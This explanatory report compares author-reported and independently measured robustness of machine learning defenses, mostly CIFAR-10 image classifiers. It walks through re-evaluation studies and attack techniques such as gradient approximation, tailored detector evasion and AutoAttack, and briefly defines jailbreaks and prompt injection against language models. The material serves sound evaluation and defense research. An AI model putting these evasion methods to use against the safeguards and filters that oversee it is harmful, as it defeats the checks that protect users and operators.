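# Author-reported and independently evaluated robustness of machine learning defenses

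## What a robustness number measures and who produces it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep giving correct or permitted outputs while someone deliberately tries to make it fail. An attacker can alter the inputs of a system in use. For example, adding faint noise to a photograph of a dog can make an image classifier label it "frog". Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. An attacker can also plant bad examples in the system's training data, which is called poisoning. Vassilev, in slides hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions failures caused by tampering with only about 0.001% of the data.

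A defense is a training method, filter or system design meant to keep a model behaving correctly under attack. Its designers usually publish the first figure for how well it works, called the author-reported number. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that one paper re-evaluates earlier defenses for every ten that propose new ones, though this ratio somewhat overstates the shortage of re-evaluations because one paper can cover several defenses. They also write that other researchers quickly show most defense papers to be wrong. The robustness gap is the author-reported accuracy under attack minus the re-evaluated accuracy, in percentage points, for the same kind of attacker.

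### An image classifier at 8/255

Most of the evidence on image classifiers comes from one test, which uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Researchers keep 10,000 of the photographs for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In the usual version of the test, the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers, each by at most 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255, about 3% of the full range, and chose it so that the correct label should stay the same.

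This small change is enough to make an ordinary classifier fail. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, a network with no defense labels 94.78% of the test images correctly without an attack and 0.0% under attack. The top-ranked defended model scores 93.68% without an attack and 73.71% under attack. Most defended models score well below that. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports mean accuracies of 87.49% without an attack and 53.44% under attack for 98 defended models from the leaderboard.

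The 8-step limit is part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, what it may know and what resources it may use. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is usually either impossible or trivial to refute. Evaluations normally assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model's structure, its trained parameters and exactly how the defense works. This follows an old rule of cryptography that a system's security may depend on a secret key but not on a secret method.

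White-box access matters because it lets the attacker compute gradients, which show how a slight change in each pixel value affects the model's error. The standard attack changes every value slightly in the direction that raises the error, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats, often hundreds of times. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) object to artificial caps on computing power. They do not consider a model that takes ten seconds to fool more robust than one that takes one second.

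*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at the 8/255 limit are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images, and that results on such small images do not carry over to larger ones. This is a fair objection to using the number to judge deployed systems. It is a weaker objection to the number as a measurement, because a detector is itself a defense, and an attacker who knows about it would try to fool both the detector and the model. Carlini and colleagues concede that pixel limits match real threats poorly, but they keep them on the grounds that a model that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail broader ones too.

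### The true figure and the figure anyone can compute

Take n test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, a trained model f, and the set Δ of all changes δ that the threat model allows. Score an image 1 if the model labels it correctly under every change in Δ, and 0 if even one change fools it. True robust accuracy is the average score:

R = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

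The bracket equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the minimum for an image is 0 if any allowed change makes the label wrong. R can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because the allowed changes include leaving the image as it is.

Nobody can compute R for a large network by trying every variant of an image. Each of the image's 3,072 values has 17 possible settings (from 8 steps down to 8 steps up), so the number of variants is about 3,780 digits long. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method avoids an explosion in computing time. Random sampling is no substitute because it can easily miss rare faults. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion.

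Evaluators therefore run attacks, which are search procedures that look for a harmful change in promising places. If A is the set of attacks someone has run, and a(x) is the altered image that attack a returns, the measured figure is:

R(A) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over a in A of 1[ f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ] ≥ R

The inequality holds because the attacks test only some of the changes in Δ, and the minimum over part of a set cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole set. Any finite set of attacks therefore gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy. For the same reason, if the model and test images are fixed, adding an attack to A can only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged.

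Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that measuring a model's robustness by attacking it always errs toward making the model look safer. They call the difference between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack. Ordinary accuracy measured on fresh images, by contrast, may come out too high or too low by chance, and these errors balance out over many tests.

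### Ten images and two attacks

Suppose a model correctly labels nine of ten unaltered test images. Attack A finds altered versions of images 1, 2 and 3 that the model mislabels, and attack B does the same for images 3, 4 and 5. Image 6 also has such a version, but neither attack finds it. In the table, 1 means that the model's answer stays correct.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
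|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Attack A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Attack B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Worst of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| All allowed changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| Proved safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

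Each attack alone gives 60%, but this agreement doesn't confirm the figure, because a real attacker can try both on every image, which leaves 40%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging. On real models the difference tends to be smaller than in this made-up case. For one CIFAR-10 model tested in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the strongest of four attacks left 35.41% on its own, and all four together left 34.22%. So 119 of the 10,000 images withstood the strongest attack but fell to at least one of the other three.

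The last row of the table shows certified robustness, a mathematically proved lower bound on robust accuracy under a stated threat model. Here the proof covers images 7 and 8. Image 9 is also safe, but the method cannot prove it. Croce and colleagues note that certified figures are often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models that were not trained to make such proofs possible. But the proved and measured figures can be close. For one small network, RobustBench lists 32.24% proved and 32.64% measured by attack, which leaves only 40 test images in doubt. However, that network labels just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

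A score that only estimates a lower bound on robustness does not guarantee that level of robustness. Goodfellow (2018) wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" about one such score, CLEVER, in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*.

### Why a second look finds a gap

Suppose the ten-image model's designers run attack A competently and publish a robustness of 60%. Outsiders then add attack B and publish 40%. The results differ even though neither group made a mistake. To be sure that nobody could lower their figure, the designers would have had to rule out every possible attack, while the outsiders needed only one that worked on an image that attack A had not broken. Later testers can also use attacks that did not exist when the designers published.

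A gap between reported and independently measured robustness is therefore weak evidence of carelessness by itself. The size of the gap and the kind of attack that produced it are stronger evidence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it targets. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without one to be of very limited use, since existing attacks were tuned against older defenses. Gradient masking occurs when a defense hides the gradients that attacks rely on without removing the weakness. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) links it to a false sense of security.

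Several entries on RobustBench fell further after they had already been through AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks:

- A model with an added filtering step, MeanSparse, went from 75.28% to 73.10% when attackers used a smooth stand-in for the parts of the model that give no usable gradient.
- Another, built on top of an existing defended network, went from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers attacked the underlying network and carried the altered images over.
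- A third dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%, largely through repetition: the testers restarted one of the attacks 30 times.

A second test can also come out higher than the first, if the outsiders' attacks are weaker. The designers of one leaderboard model had used an extra attack of their own and reached 66.56%, while AutoAttack alone gave 66.58%. That is no evidence that the model is stronger than its designers thought. The sound procedure is to pool the attacks, and the leaderboard does so by keeping a separate column for the lowest figure from any source. (The other causes of the gap, incentives and skill among them, are a separate matter from this arithmetic.)

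### When two numbers are comparable

The rule that a robustness figure can only fall applies only when the model, threat model and test images stay the same. If any of these changes, the difference between two figures reflects that change as well as the strength of the attacks.

"Same model" means the same trained parameters, not just the same method. For the entry that fell to 7.40%, RobustBench mentions a separate evaluation that reached 0.16%, but keeps the 7.40% figure because that evaluation used a different network trained with the same defense. Croce and colleagues exclude defenses that involve randomness from the leaderboard, partly because the same image may get different labels on different runs.

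The threat model has to match in detail. Several leaderboard entries use a limit of 0.031 where the others use 8/255, or roughly 0.0314, and the leaderboard flags even this trivial difference. Larger mismatches can invalidate a comparison. For example, if a defense is claimed to withstand one type of change and an attacker defeats it with another, Carlini and colleagues call the finding useful but do not count it as a break.

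Croce and Hein found that some authors had computed their figures on only a subset of the test set. With 1,000 randomly chosen images and an accuracy near 50%, chance alone can shift the result by about three percentage points in either direction, so a two-point gap may not reflect a real difference.

A model's rank also depends on which published figure a reader uses. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%. That is its AutoAttack score, and Bunzel consistently uses the AutoAttack column for all 98 models. By best-known robust accuracy, however, MeanSparse scores 73.10% and ranks second.

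### Success rates, outside testers and assurance cases

For language models, researchers more often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets a forbidden result. A lower rate is better for the defender. The forbidden result might be dangerous instructions that a user coaxes out of a chatbot (a jailbreak), or an action triggered by text planted in an email that the model reads (a prompt injection). The measured rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve.

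Testers also differ in what they count as an attempt. In the ten-image example, the two attacks succeed on five of the nine images the model had right, or 56%, but a tester who also counts the image it already had wrong would report six of ten, or 60%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve language-model defenses, largely following each defense's original procedure, and warn that their results are not necessarily comparable from one defense to the next. They also distinguish attackers by their access to the model. Some can inspect the whole model, some see the scores it assigns to possible outputs, and some see only the finished text.

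An independent evaluation is a test run by people who did not design the defense. Some evaluations are more independent than others, since outsiders may still depend on the designers for the model, the code or permission to publish. Croce and colleagues run the leaderboard's standard test themselves on models that others submit. In 2020, Croce and Hein wrote that so many defenses had failed that judging a new one without an independent test was very difficult.

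Robustness numbers matter more when they are used in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a safety or security claim. An assurance case divides a broad claim ("this filter keeps the chatbot from giving out weapon instructions") into narrower ones and provides evidence for each. These claims are typically that failures stay below some level. Attack tests alone cannot establish this, because they show only that failures reach at least the level observed. Without a proof, the people making the argument also need a reason to believe that the testers missed little. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking of any evaluation, roughly, whether it would have detected harmful inputs if the model had them. The answer depends on how hard the testers tried and how well they knew the defense, which a reader cannot judge from the final percentage alone.

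## Expert re-evaluations of individual image defenses

The oldest way to check a published defense is for a specialist to read the paper and the code, work out why earlier attacks failed, write a new attack that avoids that obstacle, and measure the model's robustness again. Four studies did this between 2017 and 2022 for 41 defenses, all but one of them for image classifiers. The designers' claims held for only two of the 41. These results are old, but they show how large the robustness gap can be and what usually caused it.

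### Detectors of altered images

By 2017, most attempts to make networks label altered images correctly had failed, and some researchers turned instead to detectors, which are meant to recognize altered images so that the system can refuse to label them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the approach. They chose the papers by date, so they could not favor the detectors that looked weakest.

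They rebuilt detectors from the papers' descriptions and considered three attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The first does not know that there is a detector. The second knows the detector's trained parameters. The third knows only the type of detector and how its designers trained it, and builds a copy to develop attacks on.

Some designers had tested their detectors with two older, weak attacks. The table gives the share of altered images that three of the detectors caught in Carlini and Wagner's own tests.

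| Detector | Images | Older attacks | Stronger attack, not tailored | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered images | Handwritten digits | nearly 100% | 98.5% | evaded every time |
| Second network reading the inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms | evaded |
| Disagreement between randomized runs | Handwritten digits | 96% | 75% | evaded, after a failed first try |

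Six of the ten schemes did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about the schemes. Against tailored attacks, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

The tailored attacks had to fool the classifier and the detector at once. Suppose the classifier gives scores Z₁(x) to Z_N(x) to its N classes, and the detector gives a score D(x) that is positive when it judges the image altered. Carlini and Wagner added an imaginary class with the score:

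Z_{N+1}(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max over j ≤ N of Z_j(x)

The imaginary class scores highest exactly when the detector flags the image, provided the largest score among the real classes is positive. An ordinary attack that gets the image classified as a chosen wrong class must therefore also evade the detector.

This recipe failed against the detector that compares randomized runs, which still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner found that the detector's score was badly scaled for the search procedure, so they wrote a different attack. A less persistent tester could have published the 60% detection rate as the result of an honest adaptive test.

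One detector found a clear statistical difference between natural and altered pictures of handwritten digits, but only because of a quirk of that dataset. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had changed them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs. Another detector did make the digits harder to attack. It raised the average change needed from 2.05 to 3.81 (measured as overall distance between two images), enough for people to begin to notice. It did not work on CIFAR-10, where it rated the altered image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

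### Gradients that lead nowhere

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined all nine papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Only four had complete code available, so the researchers reimplemented the defenses. They kept to each paper's own threat model and assumed that the attacker knew everything except the random numbers a defense would draw during a test.

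Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradient masking. If a filter rounds pixel values to one decimal place, for example, both 0.66 and 0.67 become 0.7, so a slight change in the pixel has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero and gives the attack no direction to follow, even though an adversarial image may be very close.

The attackers' answer was to run the filter normally but to pretend, when computing the gradient, that it was not there. If g is the filter, f the classifier and g(x) is close to x, then:

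∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but following it over many steps still produces an image that fools the model. Researchers call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For defenses that change the image randomly, the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.

| Defense | Images and limit | Reported | Re-measured |
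|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (pixels as strings of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (cleaning the image with a generative model) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

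The designers of the resizing defense had considered an attack over many more random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradients made it practical. Other designers qualified their claims when the evaluators wrote to them. One group stressed that its detection method was never meant as a defense. The evaluators accept that a defense that rebuilds the image from patches of clean pictures may be stronger when the attacker does not know the exact process.

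Both claims that survived re-evaluation came from adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the model at each training step and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. The best-known version, by Madry and others, kept 47% accuracy at the 0.031 limit, and the attacks did not contradict its designers' claims. The other defense, cascade adversarial training, came with a much more modest claim, and the evaluators credit its designers with running a strong attack themselves.

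In the table, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training scored 30%, well below adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the combined model against an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so the model never learned to resist a better one.

### Adaptive tests by the designers themselves

By 2020 nearly every new defense paper included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these better-tested defenses were robust. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences. Each had to illustrate a different idea, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they chose only one. They had source code for all thirteen and the designers' own trained models for many. They state that they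 report every defense they initially selected.

All thirteen defenses were much less robust than claimed. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, except for the ensemble diversity defense, where the limit was 0.01.

| Defense | Reported | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all plus adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
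| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |
| ME-Net plus adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |

The evaluators broke ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong answers, without new techniques, mostly by running existing attacks for longer. The original evaluation had used standard attacks with ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times lowered accuracy to 7%, and a few repetitions of a different kind of attack lowered it to 0%.

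Asymmetrical adversarial training, which uses ten detectors, one per class, was a harder case. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to resist their attacks because its designers seemed to have done everything right. But the designers' own attack was weak because it raised the score of whichever wrong class was currently ahead, which can also raise the score of the correct class and leave the answer unchanged. The evaluators instead targeted each wrong class in turn, lowered the competing scores and kept the best result. This reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. Doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times reduced it by only one more point, which suggests that 37% is close to the true figure.

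EMPIR combines networks of different numerical precision. Its designers reported 13.5% accuracy under attack with image changes limited to 0.1. The evaluators' attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% with a much smaller limit of 0.031.

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses and offered to send them the altered images. Twelve teams replied and confirmed the results. The evaluators also say they do not consider the underlying ideas worthless. When they removed ME-Net's image filter and attacked only the network behind it, they could not get the network's accuracy below 10%, although its designers had trained it without attacks.

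### Defenses that adjust to each image

Some defenses do extra computation on every image, such as cleaning it before classification (purification) or adjusting the network itself. They are hard to attack because the attacker has to compute gradients through the whole procedure. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) selected nine recent examples to represent the variety of methods. They assumed the attacker had full access to each defense, including any helper networks, and used the designers' code and trained models where available.

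They also measured the underlying network without the extra step. The table shows six of the nine defenses on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for all but closed-loop control, which had a limit of 2/255.

| Defense | Reported | Re-measured | Network alone | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
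| Closed-loop control | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Purification by natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Stable neural ODE | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |

The column for the network alone shows that a defense can have a small gap without adding any robustness. Of the nine defenses, the four with gaps of 36 points or more were built on networks with little or no robustness of their own. The other five had gaps of 13 points or less, but their networks already had 49% to 67% robust accuracy. None of these five defenses improved its network's robust accuracy, and four lowered it.

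AutoAttack, the software used to test the defenses, inflated the measured robustness of two defenses in the table because it returns the original image when it fails to find a harmful change. The designers had used it to generate altered images against the underlying network, then fed those images to the full defense. Since the underlying networks were fairly robust, most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. When the evaluators ran this procedure on the stable neural ODE, they measured 60.9% accuracy. Accuracy was 52.2% when they passed on the unsuccessful alterations instead of the originals.

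The evaluators did not always have the exact system that the designers had measured. For closed-loop control, no trained model was available and some settings were undocumented, so Croce and colleagues trained their own copy. Under a simple attack like the one the designers used, the copy scored 34.5%, compared with the published 50%. Some of the 44-point gap between the published 50% and the re-evaluated 5.6% may therefore come from an imperfect copy. The drop from 34.5% to 5.6% is unaffected because both figures describe the same model.

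Score-based purification kept the most accuracy under re-evaluation. It adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model in several passes. The designers' strongest attack ignored this cleaning step when computing gradients, although the true gradient was available. The evaluators used the true gradient, averaged it over 200 random draws, and cut the reported accuracy by more than half, to 33.7%. This is still a real gain because the underlying network has no robustness of its own, though a later attack could lower the figure.

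Later purification defenses use diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise step by step. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim defeated a prominent diffusion defense by Nie and others and proposed an improved one. Lee and Kim tested their own version only with the attack that had broken the earlier defense. This falls short of the standards of the 2020 study, and Räber and colleagues expect an attack tailored to the new defense to lower its reported robustness.

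Their own experiments test a kind of purification that needs less computation. It compresses an image and then restores it, to try to remove the attacker's faint noise. JPEG photo compression was an early defense of this kind, and other researchers had already broken it by writing a version with usable gradients. Räber and colleagues tested newer methods that compress images with a neural network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Some of these methods restore a blurry but faithful picture, while others invent plausible detail, such as leaf textures on a tree.

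With attack perturbations limited to 8/255, one standard network had 0.24% accuracy on JPEG-compressed images. With one neural compression method, accuracy was 8.60% when the method was set for fidelity and 21.18% when it was set for realism. The realism setting did better in every comparison. To check for gradient masking, Räber and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the compression and used its gradients in the attack. They conclude that masking does not explain the difference.

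This defense partly held up, but the evidence is weaker than in the earlier studies. The attacks took only ten steps by default, and the ensemble diversity results show that a defense can lose much more accuracy at 250 steps than at ten. The evaluators are not fully independent, because Räber apparently also led the earlier paper whose claims they re-tested. However, they criticized that paper's tests and concluded that its results came from realism, not compression as such.

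### Sabre, one line at a time

Sabre filters each input before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Diallo and Patras published it at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. They claimed that the best attacks on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defense. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke four successive versions of the code with one small change to each.

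Sabre's published results already showed signs of a problem. In one test, the attacker could change every pixel by up to half of the full range, and Sabre reportedly kept about 92.66% accuracy. Such an attacker can turn every image the same flat gray, so no model could do better than guessing. On a set of spoken commands, Sabre's reported accuracy was higher under attack (95.68%) than without one (83.57%).

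Sabre's original evaluation code overstated the defense's robustness. Sabre's filter is smooth and has a usable gradient, but the code wrapped it in BPDA, a technique for filters without one, which replaced the gradient with a poor substitute. Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the evaluation. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 5%, and to 0% when the attack used 100 steps instead of seven. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

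By Carlini's account, the designers accepted this result and then added a step that rounds the pixel values. They told him that the step had always been part of the defense and that the paper had omitted it as a minor detail. They had written their rounding function to keep the gradient usable, but an error made the gradient point away from harmful images almost everywhere. This time BPDA was the right tool, and adding it to the attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0%. On the digits, where rounding turns every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded 21% of the time. Researchers had reported a 13% success rate in 2017 against that kind of rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre seemed to reduce robustness.

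Carlini had trained the CIFAR-10 model for this second test himself because the designers could not supply one. They replied that the defense needed a different adjustment for CIFAR-10. He published his paper on May 6, 2024, and promised to test any correction. The designers released new code and a trained model in late May, and he broke that version the day it was complete. A fourth version followed on June 4.

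| Version | Change made by Carlini | CIFAR-10 accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Use the filter's own gradient | 93% (from the Sabre paper) | 0% |
| With rounding | Use a substitute gradient for the rounding | – | 0% |
| Late May | Skip a new rounding step while searching | 90% | 0% |
| June 4 | Reverse the direction of each attack step | 100% | 4% |

The fourth version had no rounding. The designers said it matched their original experiments, although they had earlier told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part of Sabre. When he ran the unmodified attack on this version, accuracy rose to 100%, whereas the paper reported 93%. Because following the gradient had raised accuracy, he reasoned that moving in the opposite direction would lower it, and it did. He sent the altered images to the designers, who by his account did not agree to check them.

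Carlini's paper prints in full a reply from Sabre's designers, which answers his criticisms of their evaluation but does not cover the later attacks. They argue that Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, which could make attacked inputs easier to classify than clean ones. They accept the argument about gray pictures in theory but say that an attack is not guaranteed to find such a change. This is a weak answer, because the attacker does not need to search for gray. They also object to Carlini's use of GPT-4, a language model, to point out flaws in their paper, but he had checked its answers himself, and a reader can confirm them without it.

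The designers' most substantial point is that they took an "adaptive" attack to mean choosing the most effective of several standard attacks for each input, and left attacks written specifically against Sabre for future work. Carlini answers that the term has an established meaning and that the paper never gave a different one. Even under the designers' definition, the originally reported accuracy does not hold up, because it collapsed after Carlini's first change, which only made their own standard attack work properly.

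### What hand-picked targets can and cannot show

These studies are strongest when they refute a specific claim. If a paper claims that a model keeps 93% accuracy under changes up to a certain limit, altered images that stay within that limit and lower its accuracy below 93% disprove the claim, no matter who found them or how. Anyone with the model can check this by running the images through it, which is why the evaluators offered them to the designers.

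A re-evaluation can show that a defense's reported accuracy is too high without establishing the true value. The new figure is still an upper bound, and evaluators often stop once they have refuted the original claim. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 43.9% for mixup inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, because further attacks required a lot of computation. That figure was already close to the 42.5% of the network without the defense, and they thought more repetitions would likely lower it.

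These re-evaluations don't establish a general failure rate for published defenses. The 2020 and 2022 studies chose targets for variety. Sabre is even less representative because its published figures could not have been right, so its failure is weak evidence about papers with believable figures. The 2018 study comes closest to a rate because it covered every eligible paper at one conference, and seven of the nine failed. But even if those nine were a random sample of all such defenses, seven failures would be compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 97%. All nine were also accepted in a single year, before adaptive testing became normal.

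Failed attacks are probably underreported, because a specialist who spends a month on a defense without breaking it has little to publish. The size of this effect is unknown. The 2018 study reported the two defenses it did not break, and the 2020 study promised to report every defense it selected, so it could not drop failed attacks later. Neither study's reporting covers defenses that the evaluators looked at informally and never selected.

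The studies are also not fully independent of one another, since Carlini is an author of three of the four and of the Sabre paper. This does not weaken any individual refutation, because others can check the altered images, but it means much of the record depends on which defenses a small group of people found interesting. A better estimate would require fixing the list of defenses before testing began and publishing a result for each one.

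## One standard attack applied to many models

Specialists who write a new attack for each defense can cover only a few defenses, and they choose which ones. In 2020 Croce and Hein assembled a fixed set of attacks, called AutoAttack, and ran it without adjustment on more than 50 models from recent papers. The sample still depended on which designers could supply a model or code. But it didn't depend on which defenses specialists found interesting enough to spend weeks on, so the results give a better idea of the typical robustness gap.

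### Four attacks with fixed settings

Most designers at the time tested their models with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack that changes an image in many small steps. Whoever runs PGD has to choose the size of the steps and a measure of the model's error to push upward, and a poor choice makes a model look robust. Croce and Hein wanted a test that left nothing to choose. AutoAttack has four parts:

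- **The cross-entropy attack** follows the gradient of the error measure that most designers use in training. It takes 100 steps. The first steps are twice as large as the permitted change, and the program trims whatever exceeds the limit. It checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the error, or if a whole interval at the same step size brought no new best result, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.
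- **The ratio attack** uses the same search with a different error measure, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10 that means every wrong class.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The evaluators count it as a success if that change is within the limit.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, looks at the model's scores, and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 tries.

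Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed, and the model gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail. In their leaderboard's documentation, Croce and colleagues demonstrate this on 50 images with simplified versions of the first two attacks. The model initially labels 46 of the images correctly. The cross-entropy attack fools it on 19 of them, and the ratio attack fools it on one of the remaining 27, which leaves 26 of 50, or 52%. On the full test set and under all four attacks, the same model scores 59.53%. Adding attacks cannot raise a score, so the 50 images must have been harder than average.

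The ratio attack exists because the cross-entropy error has a specific flaw. If zᵢ is the model's score for class i, pᵢ is the probability it derives from that score, and y is the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy error is:

∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

When the model is extremely confident, the computer rounds p_y to 1 and all the other probabilities to 0. Every term is then zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A model can get into this state just by multiplying all its scores by a large number, which doesn't change any of its labels. The ratio that Croce and Hein use instead is:

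DLR = −(z_y − highest score among the wrong classes) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1. The ratio is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If the model multiplies its scores by 100, the ratio is still −0.5, whereas p_y now differs from 1 by about e^(−200), far too little for the computer to register. (AutoAttack's version replaces the highest wrong score with the score of the class it is aiming at, and adjusts the denominator to match.)

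This flaw made one CIFAR-10 model look almost immune to attack. The model labeled 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and its accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack but 41.16% under the ratio attack.

### Results from 2020

Croce and Hein report results for 49 deterministic models. For 48 of them, AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the designers had published. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack gave 52.84%, slightly above the 52.81% its designers had obtained by running PGD with 200 steps from 180 starting points.

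The largest comparable group is 25 CIFAR-10 models with changes of up to 8/255. The gaps fall into two clusters:

| Published minus re-measured accuracy | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Under 1 point | 2 |
| 2 to 6 points | 14 |
| 6 to 11 points | 0 |
| 11 to 16 points | 2 |
| 23 to 40 points | 7 |

The median gap is 4.0 points and the mean is 11.5, but neither describes the group well because nine models account for 83% of the total. The other 16 lost 3 points on average. Their designers had tested them reasonably well, and a second team with more attacks would expect to find a few more images that fool the models. The nine models had major weaknesses that their designers had missed.

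In most cases they had missed the flaw in the cross-entropy error. For seven of the nine, the cross-entropy attack alone gives a figure above the published one or less than a percentage point below it, so a competent tester with a well-tuned search could have confirmed the published number. One network with a published accuracy of 66.9% kept 69.62% under the cross-entropy attack and 29.73% under the ratio attack. Another kept 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the ratio attack. Across all 49 models, the cross-entropy attack gave a lower figure than the published one 21 times, and the ratio attack did so 45 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ratio attack gets nine runs and the cross-entropy attack gets one, but extra runs are unlikely to explain a fall from 89% to 0%.

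These gaps changed the ranking of the defenses. The table shows the five models with the highest published figures, along with ordinary adversarial training.

| Defense | Published | Rank of 25 | AutoAttack | Rank of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first network | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled images | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
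| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 4 | 36.64% | 16 |
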